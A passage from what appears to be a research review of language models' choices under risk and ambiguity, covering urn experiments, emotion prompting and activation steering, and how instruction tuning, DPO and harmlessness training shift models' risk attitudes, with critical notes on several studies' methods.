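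The rate was close to 100 percent for most models before any attempt to change their behaviour. The researchers call this far stronger than typical human ambiguity aversion and list it among the failures that persist when models reason step by step. They name only Olmo3 Instruct as an apparent exception, so the preference seems to occur both in models that reason in writing and in Llama 3.1, which does not.

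The table sets the results for risk and ambiguity side by side.

| | Stated odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Choice offered | A sure amount or a gamble worth 5 to 15 percent more or less | Two urns with the same prize for red |
| Thinking models | Switch sharply where the expected values cross | Mostly choose the known urn nearly every time |
| Models without thinking | Often respond weakly to expected value | Mostly choose the known urn; Olmo3 Instruct follows the order of the options |
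| Main exception | Emotion prompts can make choices less sensitive to expected value | Qwen3-8B behaves erratically |

The comparison with people holds for how often the models chose the known urn, but that rate does not measure how much they disliked the unknown one. Baillon, Koellinger and Treffers (2014), in *Sadder but wiser*, found an average matching probability of 0.39 in a control group. A model that would switch to the unknown urn once the known chance fell to 0.49 would be much less averse than that group, yet it would still choose the 50–50 urn every time.

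The evidence on thinking is also limited because only two of the models tested, both Qwen3, allow a comparison with the weights held fixed. One of them, Qwen3-8B, gave erratic results that varied substantially between thinking on and off. The researchers report this while discussing the effects of sadness, so the emotional manipulation may account for part of it. Either way, the Qwen3-8B results do not clearly show how thinking affects ambiguity attitude.

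Thinking models followed expected value closely on simple gambles, but they departed from the theory under ambiguity and in some other choices about money. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B would pay up to $7.89 on average for household items that it would sell for $5.17. It also required less compensation for longer waits, whereas a consistent chooser who dislikes delay should require more.

### The model that looked neutral

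Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly chose between the two urns based on the order in which they appeared. It at first appeared neutral because it chose the known urn in only about half the trials.

Suppose a model always takes the first option, and the known urn comes first in 100 of 200 trials. The model will choose the known urn 50 percent of the time, about as often as a model that reads both options and picks at random. The two models can be told apart only by splitting the trials by order. The first model takes the known urn in every trial where it comes first and in none where it comes second, while the second model takes it about half the time in both cases.

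Randomising the order prevented a position habit from looking like ambiguity aversion here, but it made the habit look like neutrality instead. A study therefore also needs to report the choose-known rate separately for each order.

The Olmo3 Instruct model barely responded to the contents of the urns, so its answers don't measure its attitude to ambiguity and can't serve as a baseline for the Think model's. The overall rates make the Instruct model look neutral and the Think model look averse, but that difference doesn't show that training a model to reason makes it averse to ambiguity.

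### Sadness in people and in models

The researchers also tested whether an emotion unrelated to the bet changes the choice. They picked sadness for the urn task because of experiments by Baillon, Koellinger and Treffers. In the first experiment, 322 people at a German university watched either no film or a seven-minute clip meant to make them joyful, afraid or sad. They then chose between the unknown urn and known urns with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 red balls out of 100, winning if they drew red. The average matching probability, which would be 0.50 for someone neutral toward ambiguity, was 0.39 in the control group, 0.42 after either the joyful or the frightening clip, and 0.46 after the sad one.

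When red meant losing money, the sad group and the control group had the same average, 0.45. A second experiment, with 241 students at a Dutch university, used three shapes instead of two colours, so the ambiguity-neutral value for a bet on one shape was one in three. People tended to seek ambiguity in these bets, but the sad group averaged 0.38, compared with 0.44 after the joyful clip and 0.43 after the frightening one. Sadness therefore seems to move people's choices towards neutrality, whether they would otherwise avoid ambiguity or seek it, rather than simply making unknown odds more attractive. The second experiment only partly replicated the first, because the control group most like the original one averaged 0.41, which did not differ significantly from the sad group. The 2016 journal version of *Sadder but wiser* still concludes that sad people made the most ambiguity-neutral choices.

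To create sadness in the language models, the researchers used two methods. One was a prompt that told the model to pretend to feel the emotion and gave examples of how it might sound. The other was activation steering, which leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's internal activations while it writes. At chosen layers, the researchers replaced each activation h with

h + β × v / ‖v‖,

where v is a direction associated with the emotion, ‖v‖ is its length, and β sets the strength. They found the directions by comparing the models' activations on emotional and neutral texts. Anthropic (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that causally influence its output, which makes it more plausible that a direction of this kind can affect a choice.

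Steering towards sadness made Qwen3-4B and Olmo3 Think choose the known urn less often, and stronger steering lowered the rate further in Qwen3-4B. But prompting Qwen3-4B to be sad, if anything, raised the rate, although it was already so close to 100 percent that it had little room to rise. The rate stayed near 100 percent even when the prompt asked for only mild sadness.

The models' written reasoning suggests why the prompts have different effects. In one example involving fear, Qwen3-8B first wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be frightened, then that a frightened person would want security. It was working out how an emotion ought to affect someone's choice. If it reasoned the same way about sadness, it could easily conclude that a sad person would take the safer-looking urn. That is a natural guess, but Baillon and his co-authors found the opposite.

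The steering result is in the same direction as the human finding, but the two experiments measured different things. The sad group in the first human experiment still had an average matching probability below 0.50, so many of its members would presumably have chosen a known 50–50 urn over the unknown one. Their ambiguity aversion could therefore weaken considerably with little change in how often they chose the known urn. The model experiment also used only one neutral likelihood, one in two, so it can't show whether steering towards sadness would reduce ambiguity seeking at one in three, as sadness did in people.

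Steering might also have lowered the choose-known rate by making the models worse at the task. Under strong steering towards fear, Qwen3-8B wrote that it was shaking and repeatedly lost track of the question. In Qwen3-4B, strong steering made choices between gambles less responsive to expected value. A confused model could drift towards 50 percent without becoming neutral about ambiguity, as Olmo3 Instruct did for a different reason. Qwen3-4B's urn choices still varied with the size of the prize under steering, which is some evidence against this explanation for that model. Splitting the steered answers by option order would be a better check.

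The human evidence on emotion and ambiguity is also unsettled. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025) showed 186 students a wildlife film, a frightening film scene or news footage about a food safety crisis. The students then put a money value on a draw from a bag with equal numbers of red and blue discs, and on a draw from a bag with an unknown mix. The emotional clips affected valuations more when the odds were unknown, but only among men. The frightening scene increased reported fear, but how much fear a student reported did not predict their valuations. The experiment did not target sadness, but it gives reason to doubt that a particular emotion has a fixed effect on ambiguity attitude that models should reproduce.

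Fear also changed the models' attitudes to risk, where the odds are stated. A prompt asking for even mild fear could stop Qwen3-4B from gambling almost entirely. Steering had a more gradual effect, lowering the model's fitted ρ from about 0.95 towards 0.8. If the model takes probabilities at face value, that reduces the value of an even chance of $100 from about $48 to about $42. Steering also raised the weight of losses relative to gains from about 1 to about 1.5, so the model would need a possible gain of about $12 to accept an even chance of losing $8.

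### Why the known urn may cost nothing

The gambles with stated odds differ from the urns in their expected values as well as in the information given about the odds. The researchers designed the gambles so that their expected value never equalled the sure amount. The urns have the same expected value, $15 each for a $30 prize, whenever the model assigns equal probability to red and black.

In both experiments, a model could therefore be choosing the option with the higher expected value and breaking ties in favor of known odds. Such a model would switch sharply on the gambles and choose the urn with known odds 100 percent of the time. It would never give up expected money, so calling it strongly ambiguity averse would be a mistake.

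Changing the prize does not change which urn is better, under either expected value or maxmin, because both urns pay the same amount. If the prize rises from $30 to $100, for example, both expected values rise from $15 to $50. Both theories therefore have difficulty explaining why Qwen3-4B's choices vary with prize size. The model may be responding to the numbers or wording in the prompt.

A low estimate of the chance of drawing red would also explain the results. Only red wins in the prompt, so a model that gives red a 45 percent chance values the unknown urn at $13.50 and should choose the known one. Baillon and his co-authors faced the same objection in their first experiment, because participants might have suspected that the unknown urn held few red balls. They replied that such people should have expected many red balls when red meant losing, and avoided the unknown urn then too, but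 participants were slightly ambiguity seeking in that task. Their second experiment removed the problem by having people bet both on an event and on its opposite.

According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, which suggests that they give each colour a probability of 0.5. Researchers could ask a model whether it prefers to bet on red or black from that urn before offering it the known urn, and could also repeat the main choice with black as the winning colour.

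Another improvement would be to let the model answer "indifferent". The axiom tests in *Sparks of Rationality* allowed this, and Qwen3-8B gave that answer when choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, but the example urn prompt required exactly one option. Stated indifference is not always reliable, though. When offered $20 or $30, the same model reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "indifferent", but then chose the $30. Attaching a cost to choosing the known urn would be more informative.

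### Paying the model to accept unknown odds

Suppose the known urn still pays $30 for red, but the unknown urn pays $33. The known urn has an expected value of $15, and under a symmetric prior the unknown urn has one of 0.5 × 33 = $16.50. A model that chose the known urn only to break ties should now switch. If it still chooses the known urn, either it is giving up $1.50 in expected value or it is not treating red as having an even chance in the unknown urn. The known urn has the higher expected value only if the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 15/33, or about 45.5 percent.

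Risk aversion can't explain a refusal by a model with a symmetric prior, because an even chance of $33 is better than an even chance of $30 for anyone who prefers more money to less, however risk-averse they are.

Repeating the choice with black as the winning colour, and then with a larger prize, would distinguish between the remaining explanations. In the table below, the known urn always pays $30 for the winning colour and is worth $15. Each cell gives the predicted choice and the value the chooser puts on the unknown urn, assuming utility is proportional to money.

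| Chooser | Unknown urn pays $33 for red | Unknown urn pays $33 for black | Unknown urn pays $45 for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each colour 0.5 and breaks ties towards known odds | Unknown ($16.50) | Unknown ($16.50) | Unknown ($22.50) |
| Gives red 0.45 and black 0.55 | Known ($14.85) | Unknown ($18.15) | Unknown ($20.25) |
| Maxmin, with each colour between 0.4 and 0.6 | Known ($13.20) | Known ($13.20) | Unknown ($18.00) |
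| Always picks the known urn | Known | Known | Known |

The last two choosers behave the same until the prize exceeds $37.50, when it becomes large enough to compensate the maxmin chooser. The prize at which a model switches therefore measures how averse it is to ambiguity. A model that switches at $37.50 acts as if the chance of winning were 15/37.50, or 0.40. That figure depends slightly on risk attitude because the prizes are no longer equal. With ρ = 0.8, it would be about 0.42. Finding the matching probability instead would avoid this correction.

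The results of such a test could be compared with human data. In the investment experiment that Dembo and colleagues reanalysed, the prices of the securities varied between rounds, so avoiding ambiguity cost more in some rounds than in others. Kratochvíl and colleagues recorded both choices and stakes in their urn tasks.

The premium test would work best on thinking models. A premium of $1.50 on $15 is 10 percent, which is within the range of differences in the gambles with stated odds. Thinking models responded sharply to differences of that size, so if one still chose the known urn, insensitivity to the extra money would be an unlikely explanation. Many models without thinking barely responded to such differences, even when the odds were stated. If one of those kept choosing the known urn, it might be averse to ambiguity or just insensitive to the prizes. Researchers could distinguish between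 the two by first offering it two 50–50 urns, one paying $30 and the other $33.

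## Gambles with stated odds across training stages

None of the urn experiments covered so far compared a base model with its post-trained version, so they can't show whether post-training creates or removes a preference for known odds. Several studies compare models before and after a stage of training, but they use gambles with stated odds, so they measure attitudes to risk and bear on ambiguity only by analogy. If post-training makes a model answer lottery questions more consistently, it may well do the same for urn questions, but a model that becomes more cautious about lotteries has not necessarily become more averse to unknown odds.

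### One questionnaire, six models

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four were the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The other two were a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the output of that larger reasoning model.

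The first test was the Grable and Lytton risk tolerance scale, a 13-item questionnaire from financial planning. In one item, a game-show contestant can take $1,000 in cash, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 or a 5 percent chance of $100,000. These answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, respectively. A total of 23 to 28 across all items counts as average risk tolerance, and 33 or more as high.

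Each model answered under neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts. For example, the model answered as a venture capitalist under an aggressive prompt and as a retiree who can't afford losses under a cautious one. The table shows the average totals.

| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Gap between aggressive and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 | 9.80 |
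| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 | 27.46 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 | 20.24 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 | 28.68 |
| Qwen2.5 Math | 27.84 | 33.32 | 24.96 | 8.36 |
| R1-distilled Llama | 24.92 | 31.40 | 21.48 | 9.92 |

Under the neutral prompts, the Instruct versions scored 2 to 4 points lower than their base models, a small shift towards caution. The two versions differed much more in how they responded to the other prompts. Llama Instruct's gap was nearly three times base Llama's, and Qwen's gap grew by about 8 points from base to Instruct.

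A wide gap shows only how well a model follows the assigned role. The narrow gap for base Llama is harder to interpret, because a model that often picked letters at random would score near the middle of the scale under every prompt. Base Llama's average total under the neutral prompts could therefore reflect a moderate attitude or partly random answers.

Wang, Li and Chen describe all six models as risk-neutral under the neutral prompts, but an average score on this scale does not mean risk neutrality. In the game-show item, the four options have expected values of $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. A risk-neutral contestant would choose the last option, a 5 percent chance of winning, and score the maximum. A high score on items like this can come from maximising expected value or from a taste for risk, so the questionnaire can't show whether training moved a model towards expected-value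 consistency.

### Fitting a utility function to the choices

For a more exact measure, the researchers generated two sets of 10,000 questions, each offering two lotteries. One of their examples offers a choice between

A: a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of $200

B: a 60 percent chance of $120 and a 40 percent chance of $140.

Option A is riskier and has an expected value of $150, compared with $128 for Option B. In one of the two sets, the lotteries in each pair had the same expected value. In the other, the researchers generated the two lotteries in each pair independently.

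They assumed that each model follows a random-utility rule:

probability of choosing the riskier option = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(risky) − U(safe)])).

Here U is expected utility and β measures how strongly the choice responds to differences in U. When β is 0, the model chooses each option half the time. If utility equals money, the options above differ by 22 units, so a model with β = 0.01 would choose A about 55 percent of the time and one with β = 0.05 about 75 percent.

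The researchers used a Bayesian method to fit this rule with several families of utility function. They started with a rough distribution over the possible parameter values, updated it on each model's choices, and used the result to predict choices on held-out questions. The table gives the accuracy of the best-fitting function for each model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

| Model | Accuracy, different expected values (%) | Accuracy, equal expected values (%) |
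|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 69.60 | 63.88 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 93.88 | 82.98 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 74.86 | 68.56 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 82.72 | 68.56 |
| Qwen2.5 Math | 73.68 | 72.36 |
| R1-distilled Llama | 60.12 | 55.64 |

The R1-distilled model's 60.12 percent means its choices followed none of the fitted rules closely. It may have chosen partly at random, favoured one position, or used a rule that the researchers didn't try. A poor fit is separate from risk aversion, because a model that always took the safer lottery would be extremely risk-averse and very easy to predict.

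A utility function can fit a model's choices well even if the model doesn't maximize expected value. The function that fits Llama Instruct has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 3.5, where 0 would be risk-neutral. A chooser with that coefficient finds option A as good as a sure $123 and option B as good as a sure $127, so it takes B and gives up $22 in expected value. The coefficient for Qwen Instruct is about 0.56, which makes A worth $145 and B worth $128, so Qwen should take A. Both Instruct models were more predictable than their base versions on this set of lotteries, but they had very different attitudes to risk.

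The accuracy figures need some caution. A function called Epstein–Zin predicted 93.88 percent of Llama Instruct's choices, while every other family of functions predicted about 56 percent. Yet for a single lottery, the paper's version of Epstein–Zin ranks options in almost the same order as a standard function with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) and the same coefficient. CRRA should therefore have predicted the choices nearly as well, so its 55.76 percent accuracy points to a problem with the fitting.

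The scale of the utilities may be the problem. With a coefficient of 3.5, the CRRA utilities of any two prizes above $100 differ by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Only a very large β could turn such small differences into firm choices, and the starting distribution for β was weighted towards small values. A similar problem may have lowered the scores of other models. One function predicted only 31.20 percent of the R1-distilled model's choices, so reversing its predictions would have given 68.80 percent, better than the best fit reported.

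The Qwen comparison may contain a copying error. When expected values differ, the base and Instruct models have identical accuracies to two decimal places for six of the seven functions in the results, and two separate models are unlikely to agree so exactly. The Llama comparison is therefore better evidence that post-training makes choices between lotteries more predictable, but it covers only one pair of models. The researchers also used a chat format for the Instruct models and different prompts for the others, so the format changed along with the weights.

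### Which models had preference training?

In their abstract, Wang, Li and Chen report that utility functions fit pre-trained and RLHF-aligned models less well than instruction-tuned ones. They never say which of their six models is RLHF-aligned. By elimination, it is probably the R1-distilled Llama, which had the poorest fit, although distillation is not preference training.

The paper counts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as instruction-tuned but also describes it as trained to align with human preferences. The "Instruct" label on the Llama model doesn't rule out preference training either. The results therefore can't show that preference training makes choices less consistent. They may even show the opposite, if the two models that fitted best both had it.

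The figures for the R1-distilled model also don't measure the effect of written reasoning. The model had almost no room to write out its reasoning, because the researchers limited every answer to 50 tokens and showed it examples in which the answer was a single letter.

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) also combines the two stages. It compares pretrained models, including GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, with versions fine-tuned on both instructions and human feedback. Any difference therefore reflects both kinds of training together, although the title mentions only instruction tuning. The researchers also read the answers differently, comparing the likelihoods of a fixed set of answers for pretrained models but usually having the tuned models write out their choice.

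### Setting a risk attitude by example or by training

Wang, Li and Chen also tried to give models a chosen attitude to risk. They picked a target utility function, used it to generate choices between lotteries, and measured how often a model's choices on new lotteries matched those implied by the function.

The model's accuracy did not improve as the number of examples in the prompt rose from 0 to 40, and other wordings didn't help either.

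Training on the examples worked much better. With supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to produce the target's answer, accuracy ranged from 57.6 to 96.7 percent across six models and six targets. With DPO, it ranged from 84.6 to 98.3 percent and was higher in 32 of the 36 model-target combinations. Even perfect knowledge of the target would have given only 94 to nearly 100 percent, because the target's choices were partly random.

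One target was strongly risk-seeking, and all six models learned it through DPO with at least 93.7 percent accuracy. So DPO has no built-in tendency to make models cautious. If ordinary preference training makes them cautious, the cause must be the judgments it uses or how the models generalise from them. This experiment tested neither, because its training data consisted of lottery choices.

Prompts changed questionnaire scores more than DPO did. DPO on risk-seeking choices raised Llama Instruct's total from 25.64 to 28.92, whereas the aggressive prompts raised it to 42.15. Training gave precise control over choices between lotteries, but only part of the new risk attitude carried over to questions in another format.

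Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also used fine-tuning to set a model's attitude to risk. They first asked twelve models to choose between assets described by expected return and standard deviation, and found all twelve risk-averse to varying degrees. They then trained one open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels. They note that this procedure differs from learning from human comparisons.

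### Training on harmless, helpful and honest answers

A model might also become more cautious about money when developers train it for something else. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations meant to teach harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The dataset had 178 question-and-answer pairs, about 60 for each quality. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the desired answer is a refusal.

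Most of their detailed results concern Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. They call it the base model, but it was already instruction-tuned, so it is not a base model in this report's sense. They trained it further with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows how further tuning affects a finished chat model, but does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning or preference training.

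The researchers trained one version of the model on each of the three qualities and a fourth on all three. Each version answered each question 100 times. The table compares the starting model's average answers with those of the fourth version.

| Task | Scale | Starting model | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a willingness to take risks | 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Stake part of $10 on a bet with a 33 percent chance of winning 2.5 times the stake | Dollars | 5.65 | 1.05 |
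| Choose one of six lotteries with two equally likely payoffs | 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Divide money between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds | 0 (all bonds) to 10 (all stocks) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

By making the model more cautious, the training moved it further from maximising expected value on the second and third tasks. If the winnings in the second task come on top of the stake, each dollar staked gains 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155 dollars on average, so an expected-value maximiser would stake all $10. In the third task, the safest option pays a sure 28, while the two riskiest have expected values of 36.

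An earlier version of the paper, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), used a different bet, with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The average stake fell from $6.98 to $1.82 after training on all three qualities. The bet has an expected gain of zero at any stake, so staking less was more cautious but did not reduce expected value.

The two versions of the paper also name different starting models. The 2024 experiments used OpenPipe's *mistral-ft-optimized-1227*, which merges four fine-tuned Mistral models and so is not a base model either. Yet both versions report the same scores for the starting model, 56 percent on the harmlessness questions, 50 percent on helpfulness and 47.37 percent on honesty, so it is unclear which model those scores describe. The results also changed. In the 2024 version, the harmless and helpful models almost always called themselves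 risk-neutral when asked directly, but in the 2025 version all the trained models called themselves risk-averse every time.

### Telling the trained models to take risks

The 2025 paper also tested whether instructions could override the models' caution. The researchers told each model to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, then offered it the $10 bet and the choice between stocks and bonds.

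| Model and task | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, stake in dollars | 8.16 | 7.16 | 1.78 |
| Harmless version, stake in dollars | 9.00 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| Trained on all three, stake in dollars | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting model, stocks from 0 to 10 | 7.23 | 4.32 | 3.56 |
| Trained on all three, stocks from 0 to 10 | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.61 |

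When told to love risk, the harmless version of the model staked $9.00, more than the starting model did. Harmlessness training made it more cautious only under the other two instructions. This is a counterexample to Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that alignment creates a lasting bias towards risk aversion that instructions can't easily override.

The version trained on all three qualities staked $1.05 on average without any instruction and nothing when told to love risk. In the choice between stocks and bonds, it put slightly more into stocks when told to be risk-averse than when told to be neutral. This pattern looks more like a partial failure to respond to instructions than persistent risk aversion. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since the model was trained on only 178 examples.

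Other results suggest that the training changed more than the model's attitude to risk. The same version's score on a sentiment test fell from 70 to 17 percent, though its score on an IQ test changed little. In the 2024 paper, Ouyang and colleagues had models read transcripts of company earnings calls and forecast whether the firm would increase its capital spending. The average forecast fell from 0.124 to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. But an answer that the transcript gave no information counted as 0, so the fall could reflect reluctance to answer as well as gloomier forecasts. Fine-tuning the same model on 178 answers with no ethical content would help show how much of the change came from the ethical lessons.

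Ouyang and colleagues repeated the training on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model, and report a similar pattern. They estimate that a 10 percent rise in a model's score on the ethical questions goes with a 2 to 8 percent fall in its appetite for risk. They ran up to 500 trials per model, but the estimate is based on only one before-and-after change in ethics score for each of five models.

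Among existing models, those with higher safety rankings tended to be more risk-averse. But on the two tasks for which the paper gives figures in its text, safety ranking explained less than a tenth of the variation in risk attitudes.

The 2024 paper suggests that a reward function favouring safety might explain the shift. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward function, so that can't be the direct cause in this experiment. The models may have learned general caution from the example answers and applied it to money. The experiment can't show whether preference training has a similar effect, or whether the same caution makes a model avoid unknown odds.

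### Human-like choices from training on arithmetic

Human-like risky choice may not require human feedback. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu, Haijiang Yan and Thomas Griffiths trained a small language model on arithmetic, using numbers distributed roughly as people encounter them in everyday life. The model predicted people's choices between gambles better than many traditional psychological models.

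This model was not trained on ratings of chat answers or on accounts of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, so when a chat model resembles people on a task about risk, the resemblance could come from something other than preference training or memory of the research literature. However, the result is about predicting human choices, which is different from making them, and it concerns gambles with stated odds.

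### Four OpenAI models in a gambling task

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 747 people. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices. Each choice was between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and the model saw the result immediately. The instructions were to maximise total points.

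An expected-value maximiser would gamble in 55 percent of trials. GPT-4.1 and the human group both came close to that rate. GPT-4o gambled less often than GPT-4.1, and GPT-4 less often still. GPT-3.5's rate did not differ significantly from GPT-4's.

The overall gambling rate is a weak test of whether a model follows expected value, because a model that gambled at random in 55 percent of trials would match it. The fitted weight of losses relative to gains is more informative. Its average fell from 2.72 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally.

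Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models rely more on calculating expected value, but GPT-4.1's average weight on losses, 0.57, is below the 1 that an expected-value maximiser would have. If value is proportional to points, a chooser with a weight of 0.57 accepts an even chance of winning 40 points as long as the possible loss is below about 70. That limit is about 15 with GPT-3.5's weight and 40 for an expected-value maximiser. GPT-4.1's average may also be imprecise, because the fitting procedure restricted the weight to between 0.5 and 5 and the average is close to the lowest value allowed.

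The risk-aversion parameter did not differ significantly between the language models (p = 0.074). In the fitted model, the increase in gambling came mainly from a lower weight on losses and from changes in a separate tendency to gamble or hold back regardless of the amounts. Newer language models also chose more consistently, and GPT-4.1 was more consistent than people.

Wang, Liu and colleagues propose that loss aversion fell because OpenAI trained its newer models more intensively on human preferences, and because raters judging numerical problems favour the mathematically best answer. Bini and colleagues suggest that the same kind of training makes preferences more human-like. Both effects are possible, since raters might reward calculation in one problem and a familiar intuition in another. The effect of this training therefore needs a direct test. Comparing successive releases can't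 provide one, because the training data, the model design and the rest of post-training may all have changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1.

### Testing ambiguity in a base model

There may be no published test of ambiguity attitude in a base model. Fitting the same kind of choice rule to bets with unknown odds would not be enough to fill this gap. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that such a rule can't separate ambiguity attitude from distorted beliefs or noise.

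Suppose a model bets on red and chooses the known 50–50 urn in 80 percent of trials. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the random-utility rule fits this rate equally well with β = 10 and a 36 percent chance of red in the unknown urn, or with β = 30 and a 45 percent chance. The rate could also reflect ambiguity aversion in a model that assigns red an even chance. Testing bets on black as well would help separate belief from attitude toward ambiguity, but β would still be uncertain, which matters especially when the base model is noisy.

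The method that Buchanan and Foster use for open models could reduce the noise. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score of i / τ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j / τ),

where τ is the temperature. If the answer is a single letter, the difference between the scores for A and B shows how strongly the model favours one option, without any need to sample hundreds of answers. It would also be possible to check how much probability the model gives to letters other than A and B, which matters for a base model that might continue the text in some other way.

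Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, so the urns would have to appear in both orders. For example, if the known urn led by 1.0 when it came first and trailed by 0.6 when it came second, and the effects of urn and position were additive, the model would have a preference of 0.2 for the known urn and 0.8 for whichever option came first. Researchers could then repeat the measurement on the Instruct version with the same plain-text prompt, so that a change in the preference for the known urn would not be due to a different format or a different way of reading the answer.

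## Reasoning and conversational models given odds or past outcomes

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found that reasoning models mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected value. Conversational models often did not, but that made them only slightly more like people. The gap between the two groups widened when the models saw a record of past outcomes instead of the odds. Such a record leaves the true odds uncertain, so this part of the experiment goes beyond pure risk, but it does not measure ambiguity attitude because the models never chose between known and unknown odds.

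### Three pairs of gambles and two reference points

The researchers tested seven commercial models, seven open models and six checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3. The gambles resembled classic examples from psychology without copying them, which reduces the risk that a model recalls the usual answer. Each pair of gambles had a version with gains and a version with losses.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Better on average as gains | Better on average as losses |
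|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A (33 against 32.64) | B |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | A (4,000 against 3,500) | B |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B (0.80 against 0.70) | A |

Six questions stated the odds, and another 48 presented the same gambles as records of outcomes. Every question appeared with the options in both orders and with three different requests for an explanation, making 324 prompts per model. The researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They also recruited 360 adults in the United States, who answered six questions each.

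The researchers compared each model with the human sample and with a risk-neutral maximiser, which always takes the option with the higher expected value. For each prompt, they recorded how often the model picked a given option. They then correlated the model's rates with those of the human sample and the maximiser. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

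Correlation ignores some differences between a model's choice rates and a maximiser's. If a model takes the better option 60 percent of the time on every question, its rate is 0.6 where the maximiser's is 1 and 0.4 where the maximiser's is 0. The correlation is then 1, even though the model takes the worse option 40 percent of the time. The researchers also calculated the mean squared difference between the rates, 0.16 in this example, and report that the two measures usually lead to the same conclusions.

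### Far from the maximiser, but not close to people

Three commercial reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the maximiser at 0.86 to 1. The four commercial models in the conversational group, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all correlated with it at less than 0.5. Models in the same group correlated with each other at more than 0.8, and models in different groups typically at about 0.6 or less.

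None of the seven models closely resembled the human sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with human choices, at 0.42. The human sample's correlation with the maximiser was only 0.14, which the researchers attribute to having picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

A model can depart from expected value in many ways, few of which resemble how people do. People's choices correlate with the expected-value maximiser's at 0.14, so a model that correlates with the maximiser at 0.5 could correlate with people at up to 0.93. The conversational models could therefore have been much more human-like than they mostly were.

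This can happen if a model tends to pick the first option. Every question appears in both orders, so such a model's choices would have zero correlation with the maximiser's, and also with people's if the order of the options doesn't affect them. Order strongly affected the conversational models' choices but barely affected the reasoning models', and people were closer to the reasoning models in this respect.

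Noise in the human data probably lowers these correlations somewhat. The 360 people gave 2,160 answers. If the researchers spread these evenly over the 108 combinations of question and order, each human rate is based on 20 answers and has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Even a model that perfectly imitated the average person would then have a correlation below 1.

Conversational models were also more sensitive than people to the difference between gains and losses, which surprised the researchers. Their measure counts a chooser as fully consistent if it switches options whenever gains become losses, as the maximiser does. But someone who takes the sure gain of 3,500 and gambles to avoid the sure loss of 3,500 also switches, which is the typical human pattern in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. A cautious chooser who takes the sure amount both times gets the lowest possible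 score on that pair, although nothing requires opposite choices for gains and losses. A low score therefore shows that a model often did not switch, which is not always a mistake.

Three pairs of gambles also can't establish that a model is risk-neutral. If utility is money raised to some power, every exponent between about 0.73 and 1.24 leads to the maximiser's choice in all six questions with stated odds, and so to a perfect correlation with the maximiser. At the low end of that range, an even chance of $100 is as good as a sure $39, and at the high end it is as good as a sure $57.

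The small set of gambles also makes the human results unclear. An April version of the paper fitted the human choices with a standard formula from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, and got an exponent of 0.04, which means extreme risk aversion. The published version got 0.87 with a formula that lets choices be noisier for losses than for gains.

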